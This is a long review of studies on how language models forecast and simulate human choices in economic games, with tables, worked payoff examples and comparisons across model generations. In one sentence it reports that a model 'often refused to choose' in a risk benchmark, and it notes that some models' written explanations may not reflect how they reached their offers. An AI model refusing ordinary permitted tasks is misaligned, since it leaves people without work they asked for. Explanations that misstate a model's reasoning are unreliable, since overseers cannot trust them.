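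Kuang and Bicchieri's study also has a large influence on the result, because it supplied 16 of the standard experiments and about 40% of the total error. Without it, the average error falls from 12 points to about 9. Their experiments have labels such as "Social norm, approved", so the instructions to dictators apparently mentioned what other people approve of. In the experiment with that label, people gave 22.9% and GPT-4 predicted 80%. If the labels are a fair guide, GPT-4 predicted that people would follow a norm after hearing about it, and most did not. That prediction is also generous to people, but it is much more specific than predicting that they like giving money away.

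### Whether GPT-4 already knew the results

Most of these experiments were public before GPT-4's training text ended in 2021, so the model may have memorised some of the results. Memorisation would not explain why its forecasts of what people gave were too high, because it would have made them more accurate. It could only make the bias look smaller than it would be in a new situation.

Capraro and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they repeated the analysis with the 69 standard experiments that were online before 2021. GPT-4 predicted people would give 39.9%, but they gave 29.2%, an error of about 11 points. Their figures imply an error of about 15 points for the 25 newer experiments. Memorisation would produce a smaller error on the older experiments, but 16 of the 25 newer ones are Kuang and Bicchieri's, which could explain the difference instead.

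Second, they used a regression to test whether the error depended on an article's publication year or its number of citations, since a model is more likely to have memorised famous work. Neither had a significant effect. But experiments from the same article are not independent, and with only 38 articles the regression could easily have missed a moderate effect. These checks show that the overestimate also appears in older experiments, but they don't rule out memorisation.

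The near-zero correlation is better evidence that GPT-4 did not recall individual results, because a model that did would have forecast high giving where people gave a lot. It may still have remembered general findings. Reviews of the dictator game report that people cluster at giving nothing, half or everything, and researchers had published the effects of the option to take and of the word "steal" well before 2021. GPT-4's success in predicting these patterns may come more from reading about experiments than from understanding people.

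Forecasting experiments that nobody has run yet avoids the problem. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) compares models' simulated choices with existing data on cooperation, then registers predictions in advance for new versions of the games.

### Whether the "population of 1,000" matters

Capraro and colleagues used the same question about 1,000 people living in the country for every forecast. The effect of this wording is therefore unknown, but the wording could have raised the forecasts in two ways.

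The question describes a broader group than the people who took part. "People living in Germany" suggests adults of all ages, but many of the participants were students, who gave about 10 points less than other people in Engel's regression. A forecast that is too generous for students may therefore be closer to the truth for the people the question describes.

If this were the main cause, GPT-4 should have overestimated giving by more in the experiments with students than in the other experiments. Its overestimate was only 3 points larger with students, and this difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

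The other possible cause is the request for a full distribution. A forecaster who must estimate how many people make each choice may give rare choices too much weight, especially when the estimates are out of 1,000 and 50 people can seem like almost nobody. In both complete replies, GPT-4 predicted that 200 people would give nothing, 100 would fall in a band above half and 50 would give everything. The countries, currencies and sums were different, so these look like stock numbers. Asking for a single average, or for one participant's most likely choice, would show how much of the bias comes from the format.

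### Later models and other games

*A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), the published version of the study, adds a newer model, GPT-4o, and turns the collection into a public test of 106 sets of instructions with the real results. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat all failed the test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both predicted too little selfishness and too much altruism. Bard and Bing failed for more basic reasons. In the earlier paper, for example, Bard mistook the dictator game for the ultimatum game, and one of its attempts to distribute 1,000 people added up to 11,200.

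All four chatbots are old, and there seem to be no published results for their successors on this benchmark. Such results would also be harder to interpret, because the answers have been online for some time and newer models may have learned them.

The optimism also appears in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before responding. Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025), in *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, found that GPT-4 Turbo overestimated how often people would cooperate. The same group had earlier tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both were more optimistic about the other player than human participants were, according to the Leibniz Institute SAFE's *Artificial intelligence GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision making situations*. This does not by itself show that the models were wrong, since the human participants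 could have been too pessimistic. The models also cooperated more than people did, so they may have expected others to act as they would.

The best evidence about newer models comes from the trust game, and it does not support the view that models expect people to be kinder than they are. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. It examined what share of the money each model expected the second player to return, before the model had any evidence about that player.

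Yan and colleagues showed the model five past exchanges, in which first players had sent 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars, and had it predict what share the next second player would return. These amounts were tripled, so the second players received 75 dollars in total. The researchers then made up five new exchanges in which second players returned roughly the share the model had just predicted, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times.

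The chain of answers should drift towards the model's prior. Suppose that a model expects a return of $\mu$ before seeing anything and gives that expectation as much weight as $n$ dollars' worth of evidence. If second players returned a share $r$ of the 75 dollars, a model that reasons correctly will predict

$$r' = \frac{n\mu + 75r}{n + 75}$$

This lies between the evidence and the prior. If $n$ is 25, each round removes on average a quarter of the remaining distance to $\mu$, so after 30 rounds the starting point hardly matters. In practice, Yan and colleagues started their chains at nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, and each model's chains settled into the same range, usually within 20 rounds.

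The human baseline was Johnson and Mislin's review, in which people returned 37% on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast erred cynically, predicting that people would return less than they do. The predictions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, as if there were two kinds of people.

GPT-4.1 may have been accurate partly because it had memorised the human average, which comes from a well-known review in behavioural economics. The prompt also told the model to imagine being a researcher in that field. This does not explain why GPT-5.2's forecasts were too low, since GPT-5.2 is newer and presumably had access to the same literature.

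| Model | Game | Signed error | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Dictator game | +12 points | Capraro and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Dictator game | Positive | Capraro and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prisoner's dilemma | Positive | Bauer and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Trust game | Close to zero | Yan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1-Fast | Trust game | Negative | Yan and colleagues |

The newer models seem to expect less generosity from people, but they forecast a different game, and no model in the table forecast both. Returning money to someone who has just trusted you is different from giving to a stranger for no reason, so a model could be right about one and wrong about the other. Running GPT-5.2 on the dictator games would help settle whether newer models are still optimistic about people.

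There is no comparable forecast from a recent model for public goods games, but these games do show how well people can predict contributions. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), the median participant expected others to contribute 40.8 units, and the median contribution was 41.0. These participants had the advantage of answering after they had played, but an error of 12 points is large compared with theirs.

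Many other studies find that models playing or simulating a game are kinder than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who kept changing partners. The people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. Such gaps are much larger than GPT-4's forecasting error, but they come from the models' choices rather than their forecasts.

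### Two explanations for the optimism

Capraro and colleagues suggest that the training text may be too positive about people. This is one of two possible causes they give, and they do not choose between them. It is the opposite of the argument that models learn from text to expect the worst of people, and neither has been tested. Both could be true, since writing might exaggerate both violence and generosity with money.

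Some evidence suggests that training text can shift a model's expectations of people in either direction. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about people who use AI chatbots. The documents described the same tasks for every copy, but the users' motives differed between copies. Copies that had read about helpful users expected more money back in a trust game than copies that had read about exploitative ones, even when the other player was simply a person.

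The result was less clear with a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. One copy was trained on text about helpful users and another on text about exploitative ones. If they sent another player 10 dollars, which grew to 30, the first copy expected 12.60 dollars back and the second expected 13.20. Both amounts are over 40% of the 30 dollars, more than the 37% that people return on average. Reading about exploitative users made the model act with less trust, though it did not lower its forecast. The second copy sent a stranger only 1.10 dollars, while the first sent 3.40.

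The other explanation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Capraro and colleagues suggest that efforts to make GPT-4 "politically correct" at this stage may have given it a flattering view of people. Raters could also have this effect unintentionally, by giving low ratings to answers they dislike, such as a prediction that a third of people will share nothing. Capraro and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so their results can't separate the effects of the training text from those of the later training.

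## The case that models expect people to be more rational than they are

A model can also mispredict people by assuming they calculate more than they do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' predictions with people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. Only the player gains or loses in these gambles, so kindness can't affect the choice. When the models reasoned step by step, the best of them almost always predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. People did so much less reliably.

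### Expected value, and why people depart from it

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one machine pays 5 dollars for certain, while another pays 12 dollars half the time and otherwise nothing. The expected value of the second machine is

$$0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 0 = 6$$

which is more than 5. Over a hundred plays it would pay about 600 dollars, against 500 from the first machine. Many people who could play only once would still take the 5 dollars.

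People may prefer a certain 5 dollars to a 50% chance of 12 dollars because the first few dollars matter more to them than the next few. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts money into how much someone values it. If the value of a sum is its square root, the certain 5 dollars is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth only $0.5 \times \sqrt{12} = 1.73$. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) summarizes prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and replace the real probabilities with weights of their own. Someone who gives small probabilities too much weight may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, although each costs more than it pays out on average.

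Liu and colleagues count a choice as rational if it has the higher expected value, which is a stricter standard than most economists use. A person who values money by its square root and takes the 5 dollars is being consistent, but the choice is irrational by this standard. The study therefore comes closer to measuring whether models expect people to ignore risk.

### What the models predicted

The human choices came from a public dataset in which at least 15 people had faced each problem. Liu and colleagues had the models predict which machine one person would choose, predict how many people would choose each machine, and choose a machine as if they were participants. The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Claude 3 Opus did only the first task, because it was expensive to run.

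With reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions for one person had a correlation of 0.94 with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. These correlations are easier to interpret as rates of agreement. If two series consist only of zeros and ones, the mean squared error between them is the share of cases in which they differ, so the published errors show how often each model backed the machine with the higher expected value. (The human figure fits the same arithmetic, so it apparently reduces each problem to a single choice, perhaps the majority's.)

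| Predictions with reasoning | Correlation with higher expected value | Share of problems in agreement with it | Correlation with real choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 88% | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 90% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 97% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 97% | 0.61 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | 74% | |

When the models didn't reason before answering, their predictions were noisy. GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the machine with the higher expected value in only 64% of problems, less often than people chose it. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers and found that it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some of them. The claim that models expect people to be too rational therefore applies to models that reason before answering.

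Reasoning still raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and real choices from 0.48 to 0.61, because it replaced noise with a rule that people follow some of the time. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated decisions in operations management, also found that asking for reasoning often brought a model's answers closer to human data, though it improved their average more than their spread.

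A prediction about one person can also look more extreme than the belief behind it, because a forecaster who thinks that 70% of people will choose a certain machine should predict that machine every time. Asking for the share of people who will choose each machine removes this problem, and it reduced GPT-4o's root-mean-square error from about 40 percentage points to 36. But its forecasts still depended mostly on expected value, with a correlation of 0.85 with which machine had the higher expected value, while people's choices also depended on many other things.

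GPT-4o made nearly the same predictions for men and women in three age groups. When Liu and colleagues asked it what a monkey would choose, its predictions followed expected value less closely and matched human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when it was predicting for the described people. This shows that GPT-4o could predict less calculating behaviour, even though it didn't do so for humans.

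### How much the instructions explain

The prompt may have produced part of this result, because it described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that takes this literally will calculate expected values, even if it would otherwise expect people to choose differently. Liu and colleagues did not test a version without the phrase, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain.

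The payment rule may also have made people's choices look less sensible than they were. According to the prompt, participants received 10% of their winnings as a bonus, and a loss meant no bonus. Suppose one machine pays 4 dollars for certain, and the other wins or loses 20 dollars with equal probability. Their expected values are 4 dollars and 0, but the first brings a bonus of 40 cents and the second brings an average bonus of 1 dollar. Someone who cared only about the bonus should take the risky machine, and the study would count that choice as irrational. This affects only problems with possible losses.

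People may make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they really are. But nobody collected human forecasts for the 9,831 problems, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o's forecasts were worse than people's would have been.

### How models interpret other people's choices

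In the second half of the paper, the models had to infer what someone wants from a choice, instead of predicting the choice from what the person wants. Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment that Alan Jern and colleagues published in 2017, in which participants saw 47 choices between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular candy.

Psychologists model such inferences by assuming that people usually choose what they value more, but not always. If option $j$ has total value $U_j$, the probability of choosing it is

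$$p(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Suppose a black candy is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0 to someone, and a red one is worth 1. If they choose a bag with one black candy over a bag with one red, the probability that they like black rises from 50% to 73%. If the bag they turn down has two reds, the probability rises to 81%. If the bag with the black candy was the only one available, it stays at 50%.

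Jern's participants gave rankings that correlated at 0.98 with the rational rankings this kind of reasoning produces. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with the participants' rankings and 0.95 with the rational ones. Its correlation with people's rankings fell to 0.87 when the bags contained electric shocks instead of candy. Without step-by-step reasoning, its correlation with people's rankings was 0.65 for candy and 0.51 for shocks.

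Liu and colleagues conclude that models share people's expectation that others act rationally, which may explain why a model's simulated people seem believable even when they behave unlike real ones. But the two halves of the paper involve different kinds of rationality. Assuming that someone picks the candy they like, using a formula that allows for mistakes, is much safer than assuming that they multiply payoffs by probabilities, so a model could be right about candy choices and wrong about gambles without inconsistency.

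Someone who assumes people are more rational than they are can still judge them harshly. If a colleague forgets to repay 10 dollars, an observer who treats every act as deliberate will conclude that the colleague preferred to keep the money.

### Guessing a fraction of the average

Unlike gambles, another classic experiment requires players to think about each other. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction, often two-thirds, of the average. Economists call this game a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to guessing which faces other people will find prettiest.

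If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to do that picks 22, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium. People rarely go that far. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) notes that guesses in the original experiment clustered near 37, which suggests one or two steps of reasoning.

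In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the game under the conditions of 16 earlier experiments, collecting 50 answers per model for each experiment. They described the opponents and told the model it had the same skills and knowledge as them, so the task was closer to simulating such a player than to playing as itself. Against undergraduates, every model chose lower numbers on average than real students had.

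A good player should choose a number below the average they expect, so a low number doesn't by itself show that a model overestimates how rational people are. Someone who expects an average of 36 in the two-thirds game should choose 24. Dividing a model's number by the game's fraction gives the expected average that would justify its choice, ignoring the small effect of its own number.

| Player | Number chosen, half the average | Average expected of others | Number chosen, two-thirds of the average | Average expected of others |
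|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | | 36.7 | |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41 | 22.0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 39 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 25 | 16.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 18 | 14.9 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |

If the models' numbers are best replies to the play they expected, Gemini and Llama overestimated the students' reasoning in both games. Claude overestimated it in the two-thirds game but was nearly right in the other. The two GPT models overestimated it only slightly in the two-thirds game and underestimated it in the other. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes models as playing "too smart" and losing as a result. That fits Llama well, but GPT-4o chose 22.0, which was close to the best reply to real students, about 24.

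All five models clearly failed to simulate students accurately in the two-thirds game, where their averages were 14 to 34 points too low. GPT-4o sorted the models' 4,000 explanations from all the experiments. In 56% of them, the model reasoned for more than one step and then stopped, while in 20% it reasoned all the way to zero. A player who takes two steps expects others to take one, so in many of these explanations the model treated people as somewhat strategic but not perfectly logical.

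The expected depth also varied with the opponents. In a two-thirds game, Gemini chose 24.9 on average against people who had scored low on a test of reflective thinking, and 0.4 against high scorers. GPT-4o chose 20.5 against an audience at game theory conferences, slightly higher than the real audience's 19.0.

In the simplest version of the game, with two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so choosing 0 can never lose. None of the models' 500 explanations for the two-player games made this point. The models seem to have applied a familiar method that works well in a large group, without adjusting it for two players.

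### Rational is not the same as selfish

None of this shows that models think badly of people. Rationality concerns how well someone pursues their aims, whatever those aims are. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests it with four standard requirements for coherent preferences, and a person who gives everything away can meet all of them. One requirement is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

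In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the rational choice depends on the player's aims. A player who cares only about their own points should defect. But suppose a player values each point the other person gets at 0.3 of a point of their own. Each sum in the table adds 0.3 of the other person's points to the player's own.

| The other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
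| Cooperates | 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 650 | 600 + 0.3 × 90 = 627 |
| Defects | 90 + 0.3 × 600 = 270 | 200 + 0.3 × 200 = 260 |

This player should cooperate whatever the other does. Anyone who predicts that a rational person will defect also assumes that the person doesn't care about the other player, and that assumption is the cynical one, not the assumption of rationality.

A model that expects people to be rational is therefore cynical about them only if it also assumes that they care about nothing but money. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, that assumption came from the prompt. If a model made the same assumption about a dictator game, it would predict gifts of zero, about 28 points below Engel's average. In Capraro and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o instead predicted too much altruism. GPT-4o has thus overestimated both how calculating people are about gambles and how generous they are with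 money, although the two studies used different prompts.

Human players in a beauty contest game also expected language models to be both rational and cooperative (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*).

Some newer models, including GPT-5.2, predicted that people would repay less in the trust game than they did. GPT-5.2's forecasts might reflect a low opinion of people or the textbook calculation that a player who keeps the money earns more. Its forecasts of rejections in the ultimatum game would help to distinguish between these explanations.

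### What changed in newer models

No one seems to have published results for Liu and colleagues' prediction task on the reasoning models of 2026. The newer studies have models choose gambles for themselves, which is weaker evidence of how they expect people to choose. In the original study, however, GPT-4o's choices in a participant's place had a correlation of 0.93 with the higher expected value, almost the same as its predictions of other people's choices.

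By that measure, newer models' choices have moved closer to expected value. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximises expected payoff. For people, the correlation was 0.14, partly because the gambles were of a kind that brings out human departures from expected value. For models built for ordinary conversation, it was below 0.5. Tak and colleagues likewise found that switching on a model's "thinking" mode moved its choices towards expected value.

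Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested several generations of OpenAI's models. They offered each model either a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10, or a smaller certain amount, and measured the amount at which it stopped gambling. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, which is cautious. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues treat as complete indifference to risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. More capable models therefore don't always follow expected value more closely.

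Newer models are not rational in every respect, either. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat instead of a routine purchase. The effect remained large in recent models, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

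*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) may be the most informative of these studies for predictions about people. Zhang and Sarkar designed one new game and adapted three standard ones, including an auction, so that each number of reasoning steps leads to a different move. They then tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the prompt described how many steps of reasoning an opponent used, the models usually chose the best move, even when that number was as high as ten. They did much worse when they had to work out the number from 30 of the opponent's past moves. Their mistakes came from assuming the wrong number of steps, and they usually calculated the best move for that number correctly.

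## The case that there is no single expectation

The results so far are mixed. GPT-4 overestimated generosity in the dictator game, GPT-5.2 underestimated repayment in the trust game, and GPT-4o overestimated how much people calculate when they gamble. One of these errors may be typical and the others exceptions, or there may be no typical error because the answer depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, and whether the model is predicting, simulating or playing.

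Most of the evidence for this last view comes from studies in which models play games themselves, which are far more common than studies in which models predict how people will play. Models' average choices in the same game can differ by 60 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether their expectations differ as much, because a choice also depends on the player's preferences.

### What an offer can reveal

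Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has 10 dollars to divide and expects people to accept offers at the invented rates below. The proposer's expected earnings are the amount the proposer keeps times the chance that the responder accepts.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 20% | 9 dollars | 1.80 dollars |
| 3 dollars | 50% | 7 dollars | 3.50 dollars |
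| 4 dollars | 90% | 6 dollars | 5.40 dollars |
| 5 dollars | 98% | 5 dollars | 4.90 dollars |

A purely selfish proposer makes a fairly kind-looking offer of 4 dollars only because they fear rejection. Another proposer might believe that people accept anything and still offer 4 dollars, because keeping more would feel greedy. The same offer can therefore come from nearly opposite expectations of the responder.

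If an observer knew that the proposer was selfish, an offer of 4 dollars rather than 3 would mean that the proposer put the chance of acceptance for 3 dollars below about 77%, since $0.77 \times 7 \approx 5.4$. But nobody knows what a language model prefers. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that studies of people usually assume that people prefer more money to less, and that this kind of assumption is hard to justify for a model.

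Cooperation can mislead in the same way, because a player may cooperate while expecting the other to defect. In a game from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, by Cera Palatsi and colleagues, two cooperators earn 10 points each and two defectors earn 5 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns 6 and the defector 11. A player who expects the other to cooperate should therefore defect, to earn 11 rather than 10, while a player who expects the other to defect should cooperate, to earn 6 rather than 5.

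### Models that do not act on their own predictions

Even a selfish player's choice reveals a belief only if the player acts on that belief. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option on a list without writing out any reasoning. Jev played small games against an opponent that the prompt described as rational.

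In one game, Jev's options included B, which earned it 54, 2 or 83 points depending on which of three moves the opponent made, and C, which earned it 86, 85 or 62. The third move was the opponent's best whatever Jev did, so Jev should have chosen B for 83 points. It gave B a probability of only 13% and gave 79% to C, which earns more on average. When Yang and colleagues told Jev that the opponent would make the third move, the probability of B rose to 96%.

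In 90 games where the option with the highest average payoff was the wrong one, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than chance. Its play suggested that it expected the opponent to move at random. But when Yang and colleagues asked it separately what the opponent would do, it was right 90% of the time. When its own prediction was included in the prompt, it chose correctly 94% of the time.

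Models that write out their reasoning might be better at acting on their expectations. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a similar gap between expectation and action in three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, that played repeated games. The researchers used each model's internal activity to infer what the model expected its opponent to do. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that expectation would have earned more than the model's play did. The pattern was the same for expectations the models stated in words.

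A good choice doesn't prove that the belief behind it was accurate, either. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), when the opponent moved at random, a model identified it correctly only 26% of the time but made the best move 87% of the time, because always defecting is a safe choice when the opponent's strategy is uncertain. Beliefs and choices were still linked, since the model played better in most of the games when it had identified its opponent correctly. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, the model also increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, an error that could look like cynicism.

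Stronger models may be more coherent. Yamin and colleagues had models estimate the chance that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, decide what to do. If an estimate reflected all the relevant information the model had, the model's decision would give no further clue about whether the patient was ill. The decisions did give further clues, so the estimates left something out, but the difference was small for the strongest models.

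### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose divisions of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model played for itself in some prompts and advised a person in others, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

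The number before "B" in the table is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold rise in the sum | Change if the responder is a person | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | About 0 | +7 points | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +6 points | −24 points | 11.8% |
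| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −5 points | +27 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9 points | About −2 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5 points | +7 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13 points | +13 points | 36.3% |

People offer 40.4% on average in Oosterbeek and colleagues' review, while the models' offers range from far below that to far above it. Four models offered more to a person than to an AI, but Gemma offered much less. Four offered a smaller share of larger sums, but Gemma offered a larger one. The averages also hide large differences within a single model. With 10 dollars to divide with another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

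Two of the models offered more than half on average, which people rarely do. Araujo and Uhlig call this the "altruistic mode" and suspect it comes from training models to be helpful assistants. But the models' explanations often describe rejection as the main danger. Mistral, for example, advised a person to offer another AI 9 of 10 dollars to make sure of getting something.

A selfish proposer should make that offer only if an equal split had less than a one-in-five chance of acceptance, because at better odds a risky 5 dollars is worth more on average than a certain 1 dollar. Mistral's explanation probably shouldn't be taken literally, but if it is, it implies a very bleak view of the responder, even though the offer is very generous. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations may not show how a model arrived at its offer, and some are plainly confused, such as those that call giving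 away most of the money a Nash equilibrium.

One of GPT-5 mini's explanations contained the opposite argument, that a rational responder accepts anything above zero, so offering 1% earns the most.

Both habits lose money. To estimate the cost, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25% and rejects anything lower. When the models played for themselves against a person, GPT-5 mini earned about 60% less than the maximum possible under this assumption, and Mistral about 65% less. GPT-5 mini lost money mostly because its offers were too low, and Mistral because it gave away money it could have kept. Gemma's advice to a human proposer facing a human responder would have earned the proposer nothing.

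How good GPT-5 mini's offers look depends heavily on the 25% cutoff. Real responders accept some offers below it and reject some above it, and with a 10% cutoff the offers would probably have looked much better.

### Taking away the threat of rejection

Economists often compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game to separate kindness from fear of rejection. Someone who gives 40% in both games seems to be kind, while someone who offers 40% in the ultimatum game but gives 5% in the dictator game was probably worried about rejection.

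Polachek, Romano and Tonguc made this comparison with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026). They copied the instructions from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a sum of 200,000. The table gives averages over the five sums for seven of the models.

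| Model | Given in the dictator game | Offered in the ultimatum game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | +15 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% | +11 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | +4 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% | −4 points |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% | −11 points |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% | −30 points |

(The technical identifiers in the appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was really GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.)

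The usual interpretation is that Opus made its offers mostly out of fear of refusal, and GPT-5.1 mostly out of kindness. But neither motive explains why half of the ten models gave more in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, than in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish the two games. The instructions may partly explain the result. Those for the ultimatum game include the textbook argument for offering as little as possible, and a model persuaded by it would offer less in that game. The dictator instructions give similar advice but argue for it less.

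Andersen and colleagues wrote the instructions to bring out low offers, and the instructions had that effect on people too. The villagers offered 24% of the smallest sum, 12% of the largest and 19% on average. GPT-5.1's offer of 45% is far more generous than the villagers' offers, but only slightly more generous than people's offers in ordinary ultimatum games.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Every prompt began with an instruction to respond as if human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated this instruction near the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 points and Opus's by 21, while Sonnet's fell by 7. The repetition seems to add no information about how often villagers reject offers.

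DeepSeek-R1 also wrote out its reasoning before each answer. In the paper's two printed examples, the model writes that people often reject offers below 20% and that proposers typically offer 30 to 40%. It weighs this against the instructions' advice to offer the minimum, and leans towards 5 of the 20 rupees. Yet its most common offer in the ultimatum game was 1 rupee. The offers alone would suggest that it expected people to accept anything, but it had at least some knowledge that they don't. The two examples don't show what it wrote in the runs where it offered 1 rupee.

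### Comparing models' choices with people's

The best-known early comparison is *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, which Mei and colleagues published in 2024. They had chatbots play several games and compared their choices with a large set of human choices. As Cera Palatsi and colleagues summarise the results, GPT-4 was hard to distinguish from people in most games. It was more generous and trusting than people typically are in the trust game, and more cooperative than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma. Teo cites the study as evidence both that models look human in aggregate and that they are too cooperative.

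The test is less demanding than its name suggests. It draws one choice from the model and one from the human data, then checks which is more common among people. A model that always makes the most common human choice can never lose, even though no real population behaves so uniformly.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the test with four models, using Mei and colleagues' human data. GPT-4o passed in every game, although it gave away exactly half the money in all 100 of its dictator games. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it was always willing to accept 1 dollar out of 100, much less than people demand. On the same scale, the spread of choices was 0.231 for humans, 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.030 for DeepSeek-V3.

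The other models were not consistently kinder or more selfish than people either. Qwen2.5-7B gave away more than people in the dictator game and offered more in the ultimatum game, but contributed less in the public goods game. DeepSeek-V3 gave away more in the dictator game and contributed more in the public goods game. Giving the models a background, such as a gender or occupation, significantly changed 36% of the choices that Wang and colleagues compared, and making them choose from a fixed list of amounts changed 55%.

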